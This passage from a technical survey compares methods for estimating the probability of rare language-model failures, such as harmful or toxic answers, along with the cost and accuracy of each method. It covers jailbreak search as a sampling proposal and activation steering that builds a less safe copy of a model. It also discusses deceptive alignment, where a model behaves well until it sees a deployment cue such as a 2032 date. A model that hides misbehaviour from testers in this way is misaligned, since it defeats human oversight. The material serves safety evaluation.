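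Learning the twist would be difficult within ARC's budget of 65,536 model runs. For a target with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the network might have to distinguish partial inputs that have a 10⁻⁸ chance of leading to the target from others that have a 10⁻¹⁰ chance, and random completions of either would almost never produce the target. But the target logit varies from input to input, so exp(M_t(x)/T) could serve as a graded training signal from the first batch.

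The infilling trick could also be adapted to use random inputs as training data, since each one is an exact sample for whichever token the model outputs on it. Zhao and colleagues trained one infilling network that takes the given sequence as an extra input, and a similar network could take the target token. All 65,536 runs would then provide positive examples for some token, and one network could serve all 256 targets. But most of the rare targets would never appear in the training data, so the network would have to generalise from common tokens to rare ones.

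Twisted sequential Monte Carlo would also remove ITGIS's restriction to independent positions, because it can extend a particle using any distribution that gives the next token's probability. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate language model to generate more realistic inputs. A twist could steer that model towards prompts that trigger the target token, and the weights would correct for the steering.

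## How much do these methods save when the model's answer is itself random?

When the prompt is fixed and the answer is random, the proposal has to be another text generator. It must produce the event more often than the target model (the model whose failure rate we want) and give a probability for every token it writes. Some researchers make one by altering a copy of the target model. Others generate all their text with the target model and change only how they divide the sampling budget. Their reported results range from worse than naive sampling to savings by factors in the thousands, but they measured them on very different events.

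### Weights along a long answer

For an answer y of L tokens, the importance weight is a product with one ratio per token:

w(y) = Π p(y_ℓ | y_<ℓ) / q(y_ℓ | y_<ℓ), for ℓ from 1 to L,

where y_<ℓ is the text before token ℓ. As with input positions, small disagreements multiply, so the weights become more uneven as the answer gets longer. Suppose the disagreement at every token raises the average squared weight by 2%. After 20 tokens the average squared weight is 1.5, after 100 tokens it is 7, and after 500 tokens it is about 20,000. To keep it at 7 for a 500-token answer, the excess per token would have to fall to 0.4%.

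For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶ to become common, the proposal must make a typical answer in which the event occurs almost a million times more likely than it is under the target model. Ideally, the proposal differs from the target model only at the few tokens that determine whether the event occurs.

Reasoning models make the product longer because they write a long chain of intermediate text before the answer. Angell and colleagues suggest an extension of their method in which the judge reads only the final answer but the weight still covers the reasoning. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) proposes computing the weight from only the relevant part of the output, such as the finished code. This shortens the product but makes the weight approximate, because the exact probability of the code is an average over every chain of reasoning that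 could lead to it, and the program has sampled only one.

### A less safe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues use a less safe version of the target model as their proposal. They make it by shifting the model's internal activations by an adjustable amount while it generates text. A larger shift takes the proposal further from the target model and produces more harmful answers, but also more uneven weights. Two other adjustments bring the proposal back towards the target model.

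One is mixing. At every token, the program draws from

(1 − α)·(less safe model) + α·(target model),

so no single ratio can exceed 1/α. This guarantees that the proposal can produce every answer the target model can. The limit applies to each token separately, though. With α = 0.1, the ratio is at most 10 per token, which still allows a weight of 10¹⁰⁰ for a 100-token answer. The earlier cap of 10 on the whole weight applies only if the program chooses between the two models once per answer.

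The other adjustment, switching, has the less safe model write the first few tokens and the target model write the rest. After the switch, the proposal is the target model, so every later ratio is 1. In the 2% example, switching after 20 tokens reduces the average squared weight of a 500-token answer from 20,000 to 1.5. But the target model may go back to refusing, which lowers the hit rate. Switching therefore suits events that depend mostly on the opening words.

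The proposal now has three settings: the strength of the shift, the position of the switch, and α. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method. They generate answers with randomly chosen settings, keep the harmful ones, and weight each by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal that produced it. Then they pick the settings that give these answers the highest weighted log-probability. Scoring an existing answer under new settings takes one forward pass and no new sampling. Fitting three numbers also takes far fewer harmful answers than fitting a probability for every token at every position. They used 10% of the queries to choose one proposal per target model, then applied it to all the queries.

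### Harmful answers from five models

The main test used the same 313 harmful requests and five models as the earlier test of how much top-token decoding can miss. The requests come from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests with an automated grader for measuring how well jailbreaks work. Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 weighted answers to each request and compared the resulting estimates with those from naive sampling of 10,000 answers. They report that the two generally agree and that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They say 500 weighted answers are enough to estimate a probability on the order of 10⁻⁴.

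The reference values are unreliable at that level. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appears once, on average, in 10,000 answers. Even at 10⁻³, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also leaves out every request with no harmful answers among the 10,000. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included. If it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high, which makes a correct weighted estimate look too low by the same factor.

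Agreement with the reference is therefore good evidence for probabilities of 10⁻³ and above, rough evidence at 10⁻⁴, and no evidence below that. The method also gives estimates for much rarer events, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request, but these cannot be checked with this experiment.

A separate test gives some indirect support. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times and estimated each version's probability of getting a harmful answer. For 100 requests, they then drew 100 ordinary answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. With Llama-3.1-8B, at least one harmful answer appeared for 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. The figures were 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4. The weighted estimates picked out riskier wordings, although this tests how well they rank wordings more than how accurate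 each estimate is.

They also used the estimates to predict how bad the worst query in a new batch would be. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that n new queries include at least one above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If one query in a thousand exceeds τ, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing one. They estimated F from 30% of the reworded queries, and the formula predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But the new queries were rewordings of the same requests, so this does not test how well the formula predicts when users ask about different things.

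In another experiment, two models answered 20 leading but harmless questions on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 on hallucination. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior, as expected when the number of samples needed for naive sampling grows in proportion to 1/μ.

The 10–20 times saving counts only sampled answers, not the work of building and choosing the proposal or the extra forward pass that computes each answer's probability under the target model. The saving also depends on a fallible judge model. The event being estimated is that the judge labels an answer harmful, whether or not that label is correct. A proposal that steers towards truly harmful answers may hardly ever produce the harmless answers that the judge mislabels, so its estimate can fall below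 the naive estimate even when both methods work as intended.

### Training a proposal without any hits

Choosing settings by the cross-entropy method requires harmful answers to learn from. Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement by training the proposal on a differentiable stand-in for the event. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts a copy of the target model's weights. In their main experiments, the event is simply that a chosen token v appears somewhere in the answer. The stand-in is the average log-probability of v over all positions:

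S(y) = (1/L)·Σ log q(v | y_<ℓ).

This number exists for every answer, including those that never contain v, so the first batch already gives a direction for training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 128 answers from the current proposal, which starts as the target model.
2. Compute S for each answer, and a penalty R equal to the sum over positions of KL(q‖p) for the next token.
3. Change the weights of the proposal to increase the average of S − λR, treating the sampled tokens as fixed.
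4. Raise λ if the importance weights have become too uneven, and lower it if they are more even than necessary.
5. After 300 rounds, freeze the proposal, draw fresh answers, and estimate μ from the real event and the exact weights.

The penalty compares the two models over the whole vocabulary at each position, so it constrains the proposal even on tokens that the program did not draw. A poor stand-in raises the variance of the final estimate but does not bias it, as with a twist trained on a substitute target.

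Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways a stand-in can be poor. If it gives high scores to many answers outside the event, the proposal wastes draws on them. If it gives low scores to part of the event, the proposal may rarely sample that part, and the penalty cannot correct this. They therefore prefer a stand-in that is too broad to one that is too narrow. For example, if the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting important data, the stand-in could be the delete command alone. In a preliminary test, they trained a proposal to produce the token "connect" and applied it to events that also allowed other tokens or also required them. In both cases, the error grew as the event differed more from the stand-in.

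### Reference values down to 10⁻⁹

The token events have a practical advantage. A token can make its first appearance at only one position, so

μ = E[Σ p(v | y_<ℓ)·1(v has not yet appeared)],

where the average is over ordinary answers from the target model. Every answer contributes a positive amount for every token in the vocabulary, whether or not the token appears. With 1,024,000 answers of 50 tokens, this gave a relative standard error of 0.74% for a token with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Counting appearances in the same answers would have found the token with a chance of only 0.4%. These are much firmer references than ARC's values near 10⁻⁹, which rest on a handful of hits.

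The same formula can estimate the probabilities of these events without a trained proposal. An error of 0.74% from a million answers implies an error of about 66% from 128 answers. Yang and colleagues use the formula only for the reference values. Every method they compare has to work from the yes-or-no event, because most events of interest have no such formula. The savings they report are therefore relative to counting hits, and the events serve as a test with known answers.

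### Within a factor of ten, 95% of the time

Yang and colleagues measure error as |log₁₀(estimate/μ)|, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. They repeat the estimate many times and report the 95th percentile of the error. An estimate of zero has infinite error, so a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs fails at any tolerance.

They chose this measure because relative mean squared error favors estimates that are too low. An underestimate can add at most 1 to the average, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801. When they used mean squared error, one of their plots showed the largest apparent improvement over naive sampling for the token with the worst estimates, most of which were far too low.

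A method's saving is the number of answers that naive sampling needs to reach a given tolerance, divided by the number that the method needs. For a tolerance of a factor of ten, naive sampling needs about 3/μ answers. With that many answers, 95% of runs contain at least one hit, and a single hit gives an estimate of μ/3, which is within the tolerance.

Even the tightest tolerance in their averaged plots is loose, allowing an error of 0.5, or a factor of about 3. A proposal that missed half of the event on every run would have an error of only 0.3 and would pass. The results can therefore rule out that a proposal collapsed onto a small part of the event, but not that it missed one of two equally likely routes.

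### Savings with and without training

The experiments covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token answers from GPT-2 Small, Iterative Unalignment needed a geometric mean of about 1,100 answers to reach the factor-of-ten tolerance, while naive sampling needed 92 million. With only 128 answers after training, the 95th-percentile error for tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15.

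Training takes far more time than sampling. One proposal for 50-token answers took 1,067 seconds to train on an A100 graphics processor, long enough for GPT-2 Small to generate about 46,000 ordinary answers. With training time included, the average speedup between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ was 1,750 times for 10-token answers, 1,660 for 30 tokens and 949 for 50. The speedup stayed above 800 times at every tolerance plotted.

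The figure for 50 tokens also suggests some failures. If all ten events in that group had needed about 1,100 answers, the average gain would have been roughly 1,900-fold, twice the reported value, so some events must have needed far more answers.

When training takes most of the compute, the savings depend mostly on how much compute naive sampling would need. Training that takes as much compute as 46,000 ordinary answers is worthwhile only if naive sampling would need more answers than that. At the factor-of-ten tolerance, this happens when the event's probability is below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows this crossover for events that require three tokens, where "in order" means the tokens must appear in the listed sequence, with gaps allowed.

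| Event in 10 tokens from GPT-2 Small | Probability | Ordinary answers needed | Weighted answers needed | Gain in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, people, in order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42× |
| the, was, connect, in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |
| the, was, people, any order | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,927 | 384 | 0.09× |
| the, was, connect, any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11× |

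Events without a fixed order were harder because the proposal must cover six possible orders. Even without counting training, the best gain for these events was 196 times, compared with 2,090 times for ordered ones. Gemma-2 was also harder than GPT-2 Small. For 10-token answers in the 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ probability range, it needed about 1,445 weighted answers, compared with 349 for GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's vocabulary, which is five times as large, may contribute to this.

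In their third kind of event, a simple classifier gives the text a high profanity score. At a cutoff of 0.999, the event had a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ in 10-token answers from GPT-2 Small. The trained proposal needed 64 answers to reach the factor-of-ten tolerance, and naive sampling needed 34,858. Training a single-token proposal takes about 46,000 answers, more than naive sampling needed here, so a user who wanted just one estimate would gain little or nothing.

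### Comparisons with other proposals

To find out why the method worked, Yang and colleagues kept the same objective and restricted what training could change. One version added a single vector to the activations after every layer, the same at every position. Another added a fixed vector to the logits. Both saved less than changing the weights, and the difference grew as the tolerance tightened. A plausible reason is that a fixed vector cannot adapt to the text written so far, while altered weights can make the token more likely where it fits naturally without changing its probability elsewhere.

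They also replaced the gradients with the cross-entropy method. The classical version fits the proposal to high-scoring answers, weighted by p/q. After 300 rounds, it had raised the frequency of a token with probability 6 × 10⁻⁴ by a factor of only 1.6, and two rarer tokens had each appeared once in 64,000 answers. An unweighted version, which searches directly for a good activation or logit vector, saved samples on 10-token answers at some tolerances, but not measurably on 50-token answers. The gradient-trained versions used the same kind of activation and logit vectors, which suggests that the search procedure was the weak part.

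In their experiments, twisted sequential Monte Carlo did slightly worse than naive sampling, with an average gain of 0.87 times over ten tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. However, instead of training a twist function, they scored each partial answer by generating 20 two-token continuations and averaging the log-probability of the target token. Resampling then concentrated the particles on a few high-scoring beginnings. In the toxicity experiment of Zhao and colleagues, a learned twist that guided the choice of tokens was accurate with few particles, so the 0.87 figure applies to resampling with a crude score, not to learned twists.

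Yang and colleagues did not run the learned version or the activation-based method of Angell and colleagues, because both need examples of the event. This is a fair reason to leave them out at a probability of 10⁻⁹, but it also means that no direct comparison exists at the more moderate probabilities where examples are available.

### Random walks over whole answers

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* applies a Metropolis–Hastings walk to answers instead of inputs. To propose a move, the program cuts the current answer at a random position, keeps the beginning, and samples a new ending from the model. The tilted distribution is again p(y)·exp(s(y)/T)/Z for some score s.

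This move makes the acceptance ratio very simple. Take two answers of equal length that share a beginning b and have endings e and e′. The probability of the first answer times the chance of regrowing it into the second is p(b)·p(e | b)·p(e′ | b). Swapping the two answers gives the same product, so the model's probabilities cancel and

r = exp((s(y′) − s(y))/T).

The program therefore needs only the model's text and a score, not the model's weights or token probabilities. A user could run it through an ordinary interface that lets the model continue from a given beginning.

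MHIS has to estimate Z from a single temperature, which must be low enough to reach the event and high enough to visit ordinary inputs. Dorman and colleagues use ten tilts of increasing strength in each direction and add 200,000 ordinary answers. Neighbouring tilts produce overlapping sets of answers, so together they form a bridge from typical text to the tail. The program combines all the answers with the weight

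w(y) = 1 / Σ_j (α_j·exp(s(y)/T_j)/Z_j),

where α_j is the share given to tilt j. The unknown constants Z_j appear on both sides of a set of equations, which the program solves together. An answer that is common under any one of the tilts gets a moderate weight, so no single temperature has to do both jobs.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on a model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The model wrote 100-token continuations of one prompt, and they estimated how often the text was unusually hard to read, or unusually likely or unlikely according to the model. Naive sampling drew 4.2 million continuations, and the walks generated about the same total number of tokens. In the tails, the walks gave narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates, and reached values orders of magnitude rarer than naive sampling could. They do not give a single saving factor because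 the improvement depends on how far into the tail the estimate is.

There is no independent reference for checking the estimates in those deep tails. When the researchers doubled the number of steps per tilt, some of these estimates changed by nearly their own size, and they conclude that the values are likely of the right order of magnitude. The walks also revealed an unexpected failure. Much of the hardest text to read consisted of a syllable repeated dozens of times. The reading formula counts such repetition as very long words, and the model assigned it fairly high probability.

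Yang and colleagues checked the method against known values for five single-token events, giving it 1.38 times the compute needed to train and run their own proposal once. The walk estimated a probability of 6.16 × 10⁻⁴ as 6.00 × 10⁻⁴, and one of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ as 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. It found no hits for the three rarer tokens, whose probabilities ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Iterative Unalignment produced hits for all five, with estimates within 36% of the reference values. Yang and colleagues add that a walk can pass the standard convergence check without ever visiting the event.

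The choice of tilts may explain part of this failure. The walk's score was the log-probability of the token averaged over ten positions, and the strongest tilt had T = 1. If an answer makes the token 1,000 times more likely than usual at one position, the average rises by ln(1,000)/10, or about 0.69, and this tilt only doubles the answer's probability. At T = 0.1, the tilt would multiply it by 1,000. Yang and colleagues used the same tilts for every event and did not tune them, so the test shows that this schedule cannot reach events with probabilities much below 10⁻⁵. Stronger tilts might reach rarer events, or they might leave the walk stuck.

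### Splitting and merging partial answers

Weighted ensemble sampling, a method from physical simulation that Liu and colleagues brought to language models, uses no proposal at all. The target model writes every token. The program starts with N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats the following steps at a series of checkpoints:

1. Extend every partial answer to the next checkpoint with the target model, leaving its weight unchanged.
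2. Sort the partial answers into groups that seem to have similar prospects of reaching the event.
3. Give each occupied group roughly the same number of places.
4. Fill a group's places by drawing from its current members, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.

After the last token, the estimate is the total weight of the answers that show the event. Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers and ten groups, and one promising group contains a single answer with a weight of 0.001. That group gets 100 places, so the program makes 100 copies of the answer, each with a weight of 0.00001, and continues them separately. If one copy reaches the event, it adds 0.00001 to the estimate, whereas the smallest amount naive sampling could add is 0.001. A crowded group of ordinary answers loses most of its members, and the weights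 of the survivors increase.

The estimate is unbiased for any grouping. A partial answer with weight w, in a group with total weight W and n places, fills each place with probability w/W, so it gets n·w/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the total weight of the copies is w on average, the same as the original. The target model then continues every copy exactly as it would have continued the original. A bad grouping can still increase the variance of the estimate.

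For large N, Liu and colleagues show that a checkpoint contributes to the variance (multiplied by N) the sum over its groups of

π²·(U + V)/α.

Here π is the probability that the target model's partial answer belongs to the group, and α is the share of places the group gets. V measures how much the chance of reaching the event differs between members of the group. U measures how much that chance typically changes while the model writes the next stretch. A good grouping makes V small by putting together partial answers with equal chances of reaching the event. For given groups, the variance is lowest when α is proportional to π·√(U + V), so equal shares are convenient but generally not the best.

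The best way to group partial answers is by the ideal twist, the chance of reaching the event from that point, but this is unknown. Liu and colleagues use two substitutes. Early in the answer, when there is too little text to judge, they cluster the model's internal activations. Later, they group by the event's own score, such as a toxicity classifier's score for the text so far. Neither substitute requires training, though clustering requires access to the model's internals.

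### Small gains at 10⁻⁵

Liu and colleagues tested the method on toxic stories from the same 33-million-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues used. For one prompt, the event's probability was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 answers per run, the three best groupings they list improved on naive sampling by factors of 1.01, 2.02 and 2.16. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout gave a factor of 0.38, and random grouping gave 0.18. Resampling therefore does worse than naive sampling unless the groups contain real information about the outcome.

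These gains are ratios of variances estimated from the spread of 40 runs, so they are only rough. The reference value is also imprecise, with a standard error of 28%, because it comes from about 13 hits in a million answers. It therefore can't confirm the relative errors in the same comparison, some of which are as low as 1%.

Comparing variances also understates how differently typical runs behave. Naive sampling with 14,336 answers would return zero about 84% of the time, while the weighted ensemble with the best grouping did so about 3% of the time. Its variance was still nearly half that of naive sampling because occasional runs gave estimates that were far too high. A user who can do only one run would therefore prefer the weighted ensemble much more strongly than its variance gain of 2.16 suggests.

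Liu and colleagues also ran twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the activation-based method of Angell and colleagues on the same prompt with the same number of samples. They don't report gains for these two methods, but the same calculation from the reported spreads gives about 0.47 times for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 0.62 times for the activation-based method, which means both had higher variance than naive sampling on this event.

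A second test used StrongREJECT requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 answers per run. The weighted ensemble came closer to the reference than the two proposal-based methods in all three categories that Liu and colleagues tabulate. But the probabilities were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, which naive sampling can estimate well. Over five runs, the spread of the weighted ensemble's estimates was at least as large as naive sampling's would be in the two more common categories, but less than half as large in the rarest.

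Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues ran each method for toxicity scores of at least 5, then reused the answers to estimate the probability of a score of at least 3, which is about seven times the probability of a score of at least 5. The four weighted-ensemble versions were off by between 1% and 14%, while the two proposal-based methods underestimated the probability by about 60%. Liu and colleagues explain that a perfect proposal for the original event never produces answers that score at least 3 but below 5. A practical proposal can produce them and remains unbiased in principle, but it produces them so rarely that most runs miss them.

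### Why the factors do not form a ranking

The table collects the main savings, with the quality of the reference values and the treatment of training costs.

| Work | Event | Probability | Reference value | Saving over naive sampling | Training cost counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | A judge calls an answer harmful | About 10⁻⁴ and above | 10,000 answers, about one hit at 10⁻⁴ | 10–20× in samples | No |
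| Yang and colleagues | One token appears, GPT-2 Small | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Formula, error around 1% | 949–1,750× in computing time | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Three tokens appear in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.6 × 10⁻³ | Formula, error of 7% for the rarest | 0.02–35× in computing time | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Three tokens appear in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.6 × 10⁻³ | Formula, error of 9% for the rarest | 0.007–11× in computing time | Yes |
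| Dorman and colleagues | Extreme readability or log-probability | Down to values naive sampling never reached | None in the deep tail | No single factor | No training |
| Liu and colleagues | A classifier calls a story toxic | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | A million answers, about 13 hits | 0.18–2.16× in variance | No training |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from rarity alone. Suppose a method always gives the exact probability but takes as much compute as 46,000 ordinary answers. By the factor-of-ten standard, its gain would be about 0.65 times at a probability of 10⁻⁴ and 6,500 times at 10⁻⁸, only because naive sampling needs more compute at the lower probability.

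The events also differ in how easily a search can be guided toward them. The log-probability of a chosen token is available at every position of every answer and is an almost direct signal of the event. Harmfulness, which may depend on the meaning of a whole paragraph, has no comparable signal. The gain of over 800 times was for the easier kind of event, and it fell to between 11 and 35 times for the rarest three-token events, although these were more common than the events with the larger gain.

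The measures of accuracy also differ. A few extreme runs can strongly affect a variance ratio, while the 95th percentile excludes the worst 5% of runs. Because the weighted ensemble produces rare zeros and occasional large overestimates, it would probably look better by the 95th percentile than by the variance ratio.

Only Liu and colleagues ran three of these methods on the same events with the same number of samples. They found that the activation-based method had a higher variance than naive sampling, whereas its inventors report a 10–20-fold saving. These results need not conflict, because the story model, event and tuning all differed. A user choosing between the methods would learn more by testing each on a moderately rare version of their own event, with a probability near 10⁻⁴. At that probability, a million naive samples give a reference value accurate to 10%.

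## What if no input that triggers the output can be found?

Importance sampling and twisted sequential Monte Carlo are both at least as hard as adversarial search, because their estimates are zero unless at least one sample produces the target event.

### What a zero estimate rules out

With naive sampling, n draws without a hit still give an upper bound of about 3/n on μ. With importance sampling, they bound only the hit rate under the proposal. To turn that into a bound on μ, we would need the average weight of a hit, which we can't estimate from a run with no hits.

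If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10, so μ is below 30/n. With 65,536 draws, that limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the limit from naive sampling. Without such mixing, there may be no useful limit. In the earlier two-route example, weights could reach about 37,000, which puts the limit above 1.

A search that finds no triggers should reassure a developer more if it usually finds triggers that exist. Suppose one model in ten has triggers for some harmful output. If the search finds triggers in 90% of those models, finding none lowers the chance that a given model has them from 10% to about 1%. If it finds them in only 1% of those models, the chance is still 9.9%. A developer could measure how often the search succeeds by planting triggers in test models, but planted triggers may be easier to find than the ones that matter.

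### An output that nobody can search for

Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Changing one bit of the input changes about half of the output bits, in no known pattern. The best method known for finding an input with a chosen hash is essentially to try about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, inputs.

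ITGIS and MHIS would return zero here. Both rely on a score that rises as an input gets closer to triggering the output, but changing one bit of a triggering input produces a hash no closer to the chosen one than a random input's hash.

The probability is nevertheless easy to estimate. If we treat the output as random, each of the 2²⁵⁶ hashes is equally likely, so the chosen one has a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Suppose the inputs are strings of 1,000 random bits. Each hash then has an average of 2⁷⁴⁴ inputs. For a truly random function, the actual number would typically differ from this average by a fraction of only 2⁻³⁷², so the estimate would be almost exactly right even though nobody could find an input that triggers the output.

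There are too few 200-bit inputs to produce most hashes. The chance that at least one of them produces the chosen hash is about 2⁻⁵⁶, so the true probability is almost certainly zero. The estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is still right on average over all possible hashes, but wrong for each one.

The example shows that a probability can sometimes be estimated without finding a trigger, but it gives no reason to expect this to be as easy for trained networks. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to look random, whereas training selects a network's weights for the behavior they produce. The Alignment Research Center warns in a theoretical post that treating a trained network as a randomly chosen one would give a terrible estimate of how often it behaves catastrophically.

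Treating the hash as random could give an estimate that is far too low. Suppose we change the example so that the model misbehaves when the hash of a phrase in its input equals a stored value. Treating the hash as random again gives 2⁻²⁵⁶. But somebody may have created the stored value by hashing a phrase that appears in one input in a billion, in which case the true probability is 10⁻⁹. The stored value looks equally random whether or not it was created this way.

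For trained networks, ARC hopes to find internal structure that makes a similar calculation possible. In its theoretical post, ARC imagines a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 features are active at once. If the features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, the probability of a flag is 10⁻⁴⁰, and a researcher can calculate this without finding an input that activates all 20.

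The independence assumption can fail badly. *Low Probability Estimation*, a critical post by a former ARC researcher, considers a model that misbehaves when a prompt has three properties, each of which appears in two of 10,000 samples. If the properties were independent, the probability of misbehavior would be 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occurred together, it would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher. The correlation comes from the prompts people write, so even a perfect understanding of the model might not reveal it.

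### A model that waits for a cue

ARC is especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while it detects signs of training and misbehaves after deployment. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on ARC's research, describes a model that checks every input for evidence that the year is 2032 and behaves exactly as its developers want until it finds some. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would have to write documents that pass the check. Changing the dates on old news articles might not work, because a capable model could notice other details that do not fit the new dates.

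Estimating a probability makes the tester's task easier because they only need a distribution that includes some convincing documents, rather than a convincing document itself. Hilton suggests randomising details that the tester can't predict, such as the president's name. If ten details have to be right and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance, about one document in 10²⁰ is convincing, but a good enough estimator would still give the misbehaviour a positive probability.

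An importance sampler would still have to draw one of those documents. It can find the correct details gradually if each one raises the target logit a little, but if the model responds only when all ten are correct, partly correct documents give the sampler no signal to guide its search.

Hilton hopes for a method that examines the network instead. It might find three neurons that each detect one detail, and determine that the harmful behaviour follows if all three are active. It could then give an estimate above zero even if nobody knew what would activate each neuron.

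Such an estimate could be useful without being precise, because it only has to distinguish two very different probabilities. According to ARC's theoretical post, a deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, while a benign model would hardly ever produce a complicated harmful plan by accident. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe must be strict enough that a benign model can't meet it by accident.

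Even this plan would fail for some cues. The former ARC researcher repeats an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that today's computers can't factor. A random guess has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of being right, so even a perfect estimate of the probability that the model misbehaves would be too small to notice or to train against.

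Hilton suggests that in cases like this a tester might describe a distribution indirectly, for instance as all inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros. Nobody can sample from such a distribution. A method that doesn't need samples might still be able to analyze it, though Hilton does not offer one.

### From red-teaming to an estimate and back

A red team's search can become an importance sampler if it produces inputs at random and their importance weights are computable. When a language model writes test prompts one token at a time, the probability q(x) that it writes prompt x is easy to compute, because it is the product of the token probabilities. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the jailbreak search that ARC adapted for MHIS, isn't suitable in its original form, because it keeps improving a prompt until the prompt works.

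A search that returns only its successes can't serve as the proposal for importance sampling. It could return 50 working jailbreaks whether the model fails on one input in ten thousand or one in a trillion, though it would take longer in the second case. Counting the failed attempts would give the search's hit rate, but not the importance weights, which require the probability that the search arrives at each jailbreak. That probability is a sum over every sequence of attempts that could have led to the jailbreak.

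The 50 jailbreaks give a lower bound, because μ is at least the sum of their probabilities under p. But if a jailbreak has 25 tokens, each with a typical probability of one in a thousand, it adds only 10⁻⁷⁵ to the bound.

The gradient of an importance-sampling estimate shows why training a model to lower it amounts to adversarial training. Let π(x) be the probability that the model gives the harmful output on input x. (Under top-token decoding this is always 0 or 1, so training would need a smooth substitute.) For a fixed set of draws, the estimate and its gradient with respect to the model's weights are

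estimate = (1/n)·Σ w(x_i)·π(x_i)

gradient = (1/n)·Σ w(x_i)·∇π(x_i).

A training step against this gradient makes the harmful output less likely on the inputs the search sampled. Adversarial training does the same without the importance weights. In both cases, inputs on which the harmful output is extremely unlikely contribute almost nothing, so a search that finds no triggers provides almost no training signal. Hilton notes that adversarial training may focus on the triggers one kind of adversary can find, while an accurate estimate requires broad coverage of all triggers.

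Wu and Hilton also mention latent adversarial training, which looks for harmful changes to a model's internal activations instead of its input. It can provide a training signal when the search over inputs fails, but it doesn't estimate how often real inputs cause the behaviour.

### Estimating from the weights alone

ARC has since tried to estimate a network's behaviour without running it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are much simpler than language models. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights. Between layers, the network applies a simple function to each number, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random and untrained, and the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers. The task is to estimate a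 particular network's average output, given its weights.

Their method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the activations' distribution from one layer to the next. The summary consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, for which they are all zero. With cumulants up to order two, the method works as follows:

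1. Start with the inputs' means, which are 0, their variances, which are 1, and their covariances, which are 0.
2. Use the weight matrix to compute the means, variances and covariances after the multiplication. This step adds no new error.
3. Treat the results as Gaussian. Compute each number's mean and variance after ReLU, and approximate the covariances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, then apply the final weight matrix. The resulting means are the estimates.

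The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this pattern as alternating between exact steps and simplifying steps that keep the summary from growing too large.

The Gaussian approximation suits wide random networks because each number in them is a sum of many small contributions. Wu and colleagues prove that if the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. For sufficiently small error targets, their fastest version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proofs cover polynomial functions between the layers, not ReLU, and assume a fixed number of layers.

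In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a check of whether its input exceeds 3, so the average output is the probability that it does. They used networks with four hidden layers, tracked cumulants up to order three, and gave naive sampling a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 samples.

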